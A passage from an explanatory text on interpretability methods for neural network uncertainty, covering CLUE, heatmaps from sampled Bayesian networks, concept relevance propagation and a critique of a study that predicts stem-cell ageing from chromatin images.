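| Agreement between repeated runs (higher is better) | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
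| Deletion test on the uncertainty (lower is better) | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Rise in rank of a feature set to an extreme value (higher is better) | 0.715 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |

SHAP and LIME estimate their scores from random samples, so the variance between heatmaps includes sampling error as well as disagreement between networks. SHAP's rankings were almost unrelated from one run to the next, yet it scored best on sensitivity. The deletion test barely distinguished between the methods. When the test is applied to uncertainty, removing a feature can also create new uncertainty by making the input unfamiliar.

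On the wine data, most measures ranked the methods fairly consistently from one sample to the next, but the measures did not all test the same thing. Even the two meant to check whether uncertainty carries through to the feature scores gave almost uncorrelated results. On the digits, inverting the colours of a patch tended to lower its rank with every method, and Schiller and colleagues couldn't tell whether the attributions or the measure was at fault. They conclude that no single measure is enough to judge these methods.

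None of these measures involves people. The medical researchers Wang and colleagues, who produced the lung-cancer example in the first section, did run a study with medical experts. Their method trains a second network to reconstruct a patient's data from the first network's hidden features. The uncertainty is

U = Σⱼ |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ| · ωⱼ

where x̂ⱼ is the reconstructed value of feature j and ωⱼ is the feature's share of the attribution for the prediction. Each term of the sum is one feature's contribution. Compared with seeing only U, seeing the contributions increased the experts' confidence in correct predictions and reduced it in wrong ones.

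### CLUE

A user may also want to know what would have to change for the network to become more certain. CLUE, which Antorán and colleagues introduced in *Getting a CLUE* (2020), takes an uncertain input and returns a similar, plausible one with less uncertainty. It resembles activation maximisation with a generator, except that the search starts from a given input and lowers the uncertainty instead of raising a logit. In outline, it adjusts the generator's code z to minimise

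H(G(z)) + λ · d(G(z), x₀)

where G(z) is the generated input, H its uncertainty and d its distance from the original x₀. The differences between the two inputs show which features caused the doubt.

Suppose a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9. Let t run from 0 at the original image to 1 at a clear 9, with an uncertainty of (1 − t)² and a distance penalty of λt². CLUE minimises the sum of the two, so it stops at t = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 it stops halfway, where the uncertainty is 0.25, and with λ = 0.25 it stops at t = 0.8, where the uncertainty is 0.04. Because CLUE balances reducing uncertainty against staying close to the original, the network may still be somewhat uncertain about the result.

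The same digit might become just as clear if changed into a 4, but a single search returns only one answer. In *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021), Ley, Bhatt and Weller therefore developed δ-CLUE, which collects several answers within a distance δ of the original digit's code. They also note that CLUE is slow. In their paper on gradient-based uncertainty attribution, Wang and colleagues add that generative models are hard to train and can be unreliable for complex tasks.

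The generator also limits what CLUE can explain. If the generator has learned to draw only cats and dogs, the search might turn a fox into a dog. The network would then be more certain, but the user would learn little about the real problem, the lack of foxes in the training data.

### Heatmaps from many networks

One can measure the uncertainty of an explanation, rather than explain the uncertainty of a prediction. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025) draw about 100 networks from an approximate posterior, using dropout, a Laplace approximation or an ensemble. They make a heatmap of the same image with each network, then summarise the scores at each pixel across the heatmaps.

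For the gradient and Integrated Gradients, averaging the networks' heatmaps gives the heatmap of their average output, because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. Bykov and colleagues take the 5th percentile of each pixel's scores, which they call the intersection, to show what the networks share. The 95th percentile, or union, includes features that only a few networks use. If a cat's eyes score 0.8 in all 100 networks, and its whiskers score 0.6 in ten and 0 in the rest, the intersection gives the eyes 0.8 and the whiskers 0. The union gives them 0.8 and 0.6. In one of their ImageNet examples, the intersection highlighted a cat's eyes and nose, and the union also included the whiskers.

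These summaries can hide which features each network uses together. If half the networks rely only on x1, scoring (1, 0), and half only on x2, scoring (0, 1), the intersection is (0, 0) and the union is (1, 1). The average, (0.5, 0.5), makes it look as if every network uses both. Bykov and colleagues therefore also group similar heatmaps with SpRAy, the program that helped to uncover the blue-padding shortcut. They found seven groups for a picture of trousers, but they don't claim that each corresponds to a separate region of the posterior.

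They tested the summaries on handwritten digits placed over unrelated photographs. With an ensemble of 100 networks, all of the positive relevance in the intersection maps fell on the digit, compared with 94% for the average and 77% for the union. But the union ranked digit pixels above background pixels 88% of the time, compared with 50% for the average and 16% for the intersection. Part of this difference may reflect variation between networks rather than the importance of the pixels, because a high percentile gives a high score to any pixel on which the networks disagree. For example, a pixel whose scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 has a 95th percentile of 1.64 and a 5th percentile of −1.64.

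Bykov and colleagues suggest that pathologists could use the intersection to find the most reliable evidence of cancer and the union to avoid missing small tumours. On lung tissue, a location marked as a cancer cell outranked an unmarked one with probability 0.72 for the 99th percentile and 0.65 for an ordinary heatmap. They have not yet tested whether the maps help pathologists.

### Why a stable heatmap can be wrong

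All the sampled networks learn from the same data, so they can learn the same shortcut. Bykov and colleagues found that the source tags on the PASCAL VOC horse pictures remained prominent in the intersection. Here a stable heatmap may correctly show what the network relies on, even though the tags have nothing to do with horses.

Bykov and colleagues go further and say the stable maps confirm that the network relied on the tags. That conclusion is too strong, because Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps often highlight a visible tag even for networks that don't depend on it. Removing the tag and rerunning the network, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, is still necessary.

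The heatmaps can also all share a fault of the attribution method. If the sampled networks are slightly different versions of the capped-sum network, saturation makes every gradient zero at (1, 1), so the heatmaps are identical and all misleading. Finally, the sampled networks may be too similar to represent the posterior, as they often are with dropout.

Instability doesn't prove that a heatmap is wrong either. In the example where half the networks use x1 and half use x2, each heatmap correctly describes its own network.

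### Concept relevance propagation

A heatmap shows where the evidence for a prediction is, and activation maximisation shows what a unit responds to, but neither shows which units mattered for one prediction. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that identifies them. Given a network, an image and a class, it returns the most relevant internal channels, with a heatmap and a set of example images for each.

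The program first runs LRP and ranks the channels in a layer by their relevance. To make a heatmap for one channel, it sets the relevance of all the others in that layer to zero and continues backwards to the pixels. In the earlier LRP example, units A and B together gave x1 a score of 4 and x2 a score of 0. Keeping only A gives x1 a score of 3 and x2 a score of −2, while keeping only B gives them scores of 1 and 2. The separate maps show that x2 had opposite effects through A and B, which cancel in the ordinary heatmap.

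Achtibat and colleagues choose example images from real photographs in which the channel was most relevant to a class, instead of those that activated it most. This matters because a channel can be active without supporting the prediction. In one network, for example, four channels responded to buttons and keys. Those for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop computer", while one for keyboard keys did the reverse.

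In a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted the head. Concept relevance propagation showed that channels for dotted plumage, a red spot and black eyes contributed, and that the dots mattered most. The researchers named the channels by looking at the example images, so a name may not match what the channel detects.

The method also exposed a shortcut in ImageNet. A heatmap for a picture of a safe highlighted a watermark, and example images for one of the responsible channels showed that it detected thin white writing. The same channel was relevant to watermarked pictures of whistles, mops and screws. Switching off the 20 most relevant channels showed that the watermark helped the network but wasn't decisive for the picture of the safe. The channel also had legitimate uses, such as detecting a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs, so removing it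 could harm other classes.

In a user study, people judged whether a black border around an image had influenced a network's prediction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the five methods.

| Explanation | Border had an influence | Border had no influence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 |

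This is better evidence of usefulness than most heatmaps have, but the participants knew which artefact to look for, so the study doesn't show that they would have discovered an unsuspected shortcut. They also did best with concept relevance propagation but rated it the least clear method. They were most confident with Integrated Gradients, even though their accuracy with it was close to chance.

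### A study of ageing blood stem cells

Iáñez Picazo, Mejía‐Ramírez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hematopoietic Stem Cell Aging From 3D Chromatin Images*, used all three methods in one study. They trained a network called ChromAgeNet on images of cell nuclei with dyed DNA to distinguish blood stem cells of young mice from those of aged mice. The network gives each two-dimensional slice a probability of coming from a young cell, and the average over the slices is the nucleus's "youthful score". A randomly chosen young nucleus scored higher than a randomly chosen aged one 77% of the time.

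For uncertainty, Iáñez Picazo and colleagues calibrated the probabilities and reported an expected calibration error of 0.02. They fitted the calibration on the validation nuclei, so the error on new cells may be higher.

Activation maximisation used 30 steps of gradient ascent to produce images for the network's convolutional filters. The images showed textures that became more complex in deeper layers. They gave an impression of what the filters respond to, but did not show which patterns determined the age of a particular nucleus.

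The researchers applied SHAP to two models. The first was a tree-based model that used measurements such as the size and texture of the nucleus, and SHAP showed that several measures of irregular texture were important. The second was ChromAgeNet, where they used SHAP to score the pixels of 1,000 slices per class. Most slices contained some evidence for both ages, especially inside the nucleus.

The main findings about location came from occlusion, which did best on a faithfulness measure among the attribution methods compared. In young cells, the occlusion maps emphasised the edge of the nucleus. In aged cells, they often emphasised large, bright clumps of DNA. These patterns agree with earlier biological research, but the maps show what the network responds to, not what causes ageing.

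The network had classified all 2,000 slices in the SHAP analysis correctly and with high confidence. It assigned the young slices a probability above 0.9 of being young, and the aged slices a probability below 0.1. This selection makes clear examples easier to compare, but it excludes every misclassified slice, so it can't show what caused the network's errors. In one validation split, the network misclassified 22% of young nuclei and 39% of aged ones.

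The researchers' finding that positive scores were more prominent in young cells follows largely from how they chose the slices. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of 2.2, and 0.1 to −2.2. If the baseline has a logit of 0, completeness requires the SHAP scores to total more than 2.2 in every young slice and less than −2.2 in every aged one. The sample is also less varied than the number of slices suggests, because each nucleus supplied about 74 on average.

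The omission matters most for the study's drug tests. Two drugs raised the average youthful score of aged cells from 0.34 to about 0.55, close to the average for untreated young cells. Scores like these lie in the middle of the range that the SHAP analysis excluded. One texture measure fell after treatment with these drugs, but such measures were only modestly related to ChromAgeNet's scores. To find out what the network responded to in the treated cells, the researchers would need to make attribution maps for those cells, including the uncertain ones.
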